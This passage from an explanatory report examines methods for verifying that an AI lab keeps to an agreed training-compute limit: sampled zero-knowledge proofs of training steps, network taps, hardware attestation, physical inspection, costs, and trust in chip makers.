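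Their own blueprint, from June 2026, avoids most of this overhead by proving only a random selection of the work. Before training, A publishes hashes of its data, its starting model and a description of its training method. During the run, A's chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and taps record the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks a step at random. A repeats that step on ordinary chips and produces a zero-knowledge proof that a sample of the results is correct. If at least 1 percent of the results were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would have at most about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing them all.

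The proofs also keep a running total of the operations:

total after this step = total after the previous step + operations in this step

A commits to a maximum before training begins, and can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds it. If each step took 10^20 operations, A would reach the limit of 10^26 after a million steps. This gives B almost exactly what it wants, but only for the run that A declares. A could do a second, undeclared run on other chips, so an auditor would still have to account for all of A's chip-hours.

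Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that a proof of concept could be ready for deployment in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. They estimate that the method would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time they repeat a calculation. The figures for that part come from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, and nobody has measured the total added cost for the larger model.

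The blueprint also lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a complete language model in the number formats that chips use, which nobody has done. Backpropagation is the calculation that works out how to adjust a model during training. The first target is a model with just a million parameters. If such a proof is impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the method. They also need a faster way to make one part of the training repeatable, and a reliable way to match the data on the cables to the calculations on the chips.

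Even a successful proof of concept would cover only part of what leading labs do. The blueprint is for pre-training in one data center, using a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or "mixture-of-experts" models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A and B should probably not count on having a usable tool by 2029.

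### What has worked on real machines

Some of the parts already work, but mostly at a small scale or for other purposes:

| Method | Already working | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Commercial AI services that protect users' data | Use in frontier training runs |
| Network taps | Recording traffic for stock exchanges and security teams | Hashing AI traffic when the operator might cheat |
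| Repeating jobs exactly | A model with 4 billion parameters | Routine checks on large clusters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | One pass or one fine-tuning step, for models with 13 billion parameters | A full training run |
| Processors that issue receipts | Designs | The hardware |

Gloria Z. says that Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use trusted execution environments (TEEs) in AI products. Deutsche Börse, which started the banks' joint cloud audits, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network.

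Engineers have also begun tests on real AI servers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026 but gives no results. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed where an independent team tries to defeat the checks. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the results will be published even if the attackers succeed, and Lucid can't review the team's plan in advance. The first version has two servers with eight H100s each. That is a sensible start, but A rents almost 2,000 times as many chips.

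Researchers are also increasingly interested in whether chips do only inference, which is a different question from B's. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing support for proving this first. Lui thinks a limit on training compute is harder to check, but points out that it would let some training continue. Inference checks could still help B. If an auditor could confirm that 10,000 of A's 30,000 chips did only inference, B could leave them out of the training total.

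### What people would still have to do

None of these methods can find a chip that nobody has connected to them. People would still have to count H's chips, compare the count with its purchases and look for data centers that H hadn't listed. They would also need to install the taps and check that no cable bypassed them. Baker and colleagues suggest putting tamper-evident taps on the connections of every AI chip, or at least one tap for each server.

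After that, someone would have to guard the equipment. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Inspectors would also check random samples of the parts that split and direct the light in the cables. These parts contain no software, and the simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so an inspector could look for tampering with a microscope. If necessary, the inspector could swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

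Technology could reduce the number of visits. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining the chips' signed reports with tamper-evident cameras and door records that outsiders could check. Much of the technology exists, but there are no precise standards that A and B could write into a contract.

More access can also make up for missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately. David (in Somerville) (2026) expects, in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check on each other.

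### Cost, secrets and chip makers

Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data center cost to build, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. But the estimate for the taps depends on how much traffic crosses the edge, which outsiders don't know, and the labs would also have to pay for guards and the sealed computers. Zero-knowledge proofs would cost more. If they added 2 to 10 percent to A's $324 million rental, they would cost about $6 million to $32 million, compared with the $5 million assumed earlier for a quarterly audit of one provider.

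A might object more strongly to the sealed computers, because some of them would belong to B's side and would handle A's models and customers' data. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits could matter. The proposed defense is to cut the computers off from all other networks, let A see everything that leaves, and delay or batch messages so that their timing reveals nothing. The installation might fill only three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than a data center. Nobody has shown that these measures would stop a determined attacker, and zero-knowledge proofs, which would avoid the problem, aren't ready.

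Unintentional errors could also look like cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that chips silently produce an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. At that rate, A's 64.8 million chip-hours would contain roughly 650 to 6,500 errors. A random sample would include few of them, but a single mismatch could lead to an accusation. Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly before anyone relies on it and agreeing on how to investigate mismatches.

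The hardest objection to hardware attestation is that B has to trust the chip's maker. The maker, or a thief who stole its keys, could make a false report look genuine. H might also try to extract a key, since it has the chips in its own buildings and current designs offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Inspecting a chip doesn't remove the need to trust its maker, because researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

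Gloria Z replies that AI companies already have a commercial reason to make TEEs trustworthy, because their customers want privacy. Cankaya would avoid depending on any one chip by having each side check the results on its own computers. Two competing companies might accept more risk than two hostile governments, and could decide that Nvidia's certificate was good enough. They would have less reason to accept a certificate from Google or Amazon, which design some of the AI chips in their own data centers. If H were Google or Amazon, the certificate would come from the company whose statement B was trying to check.
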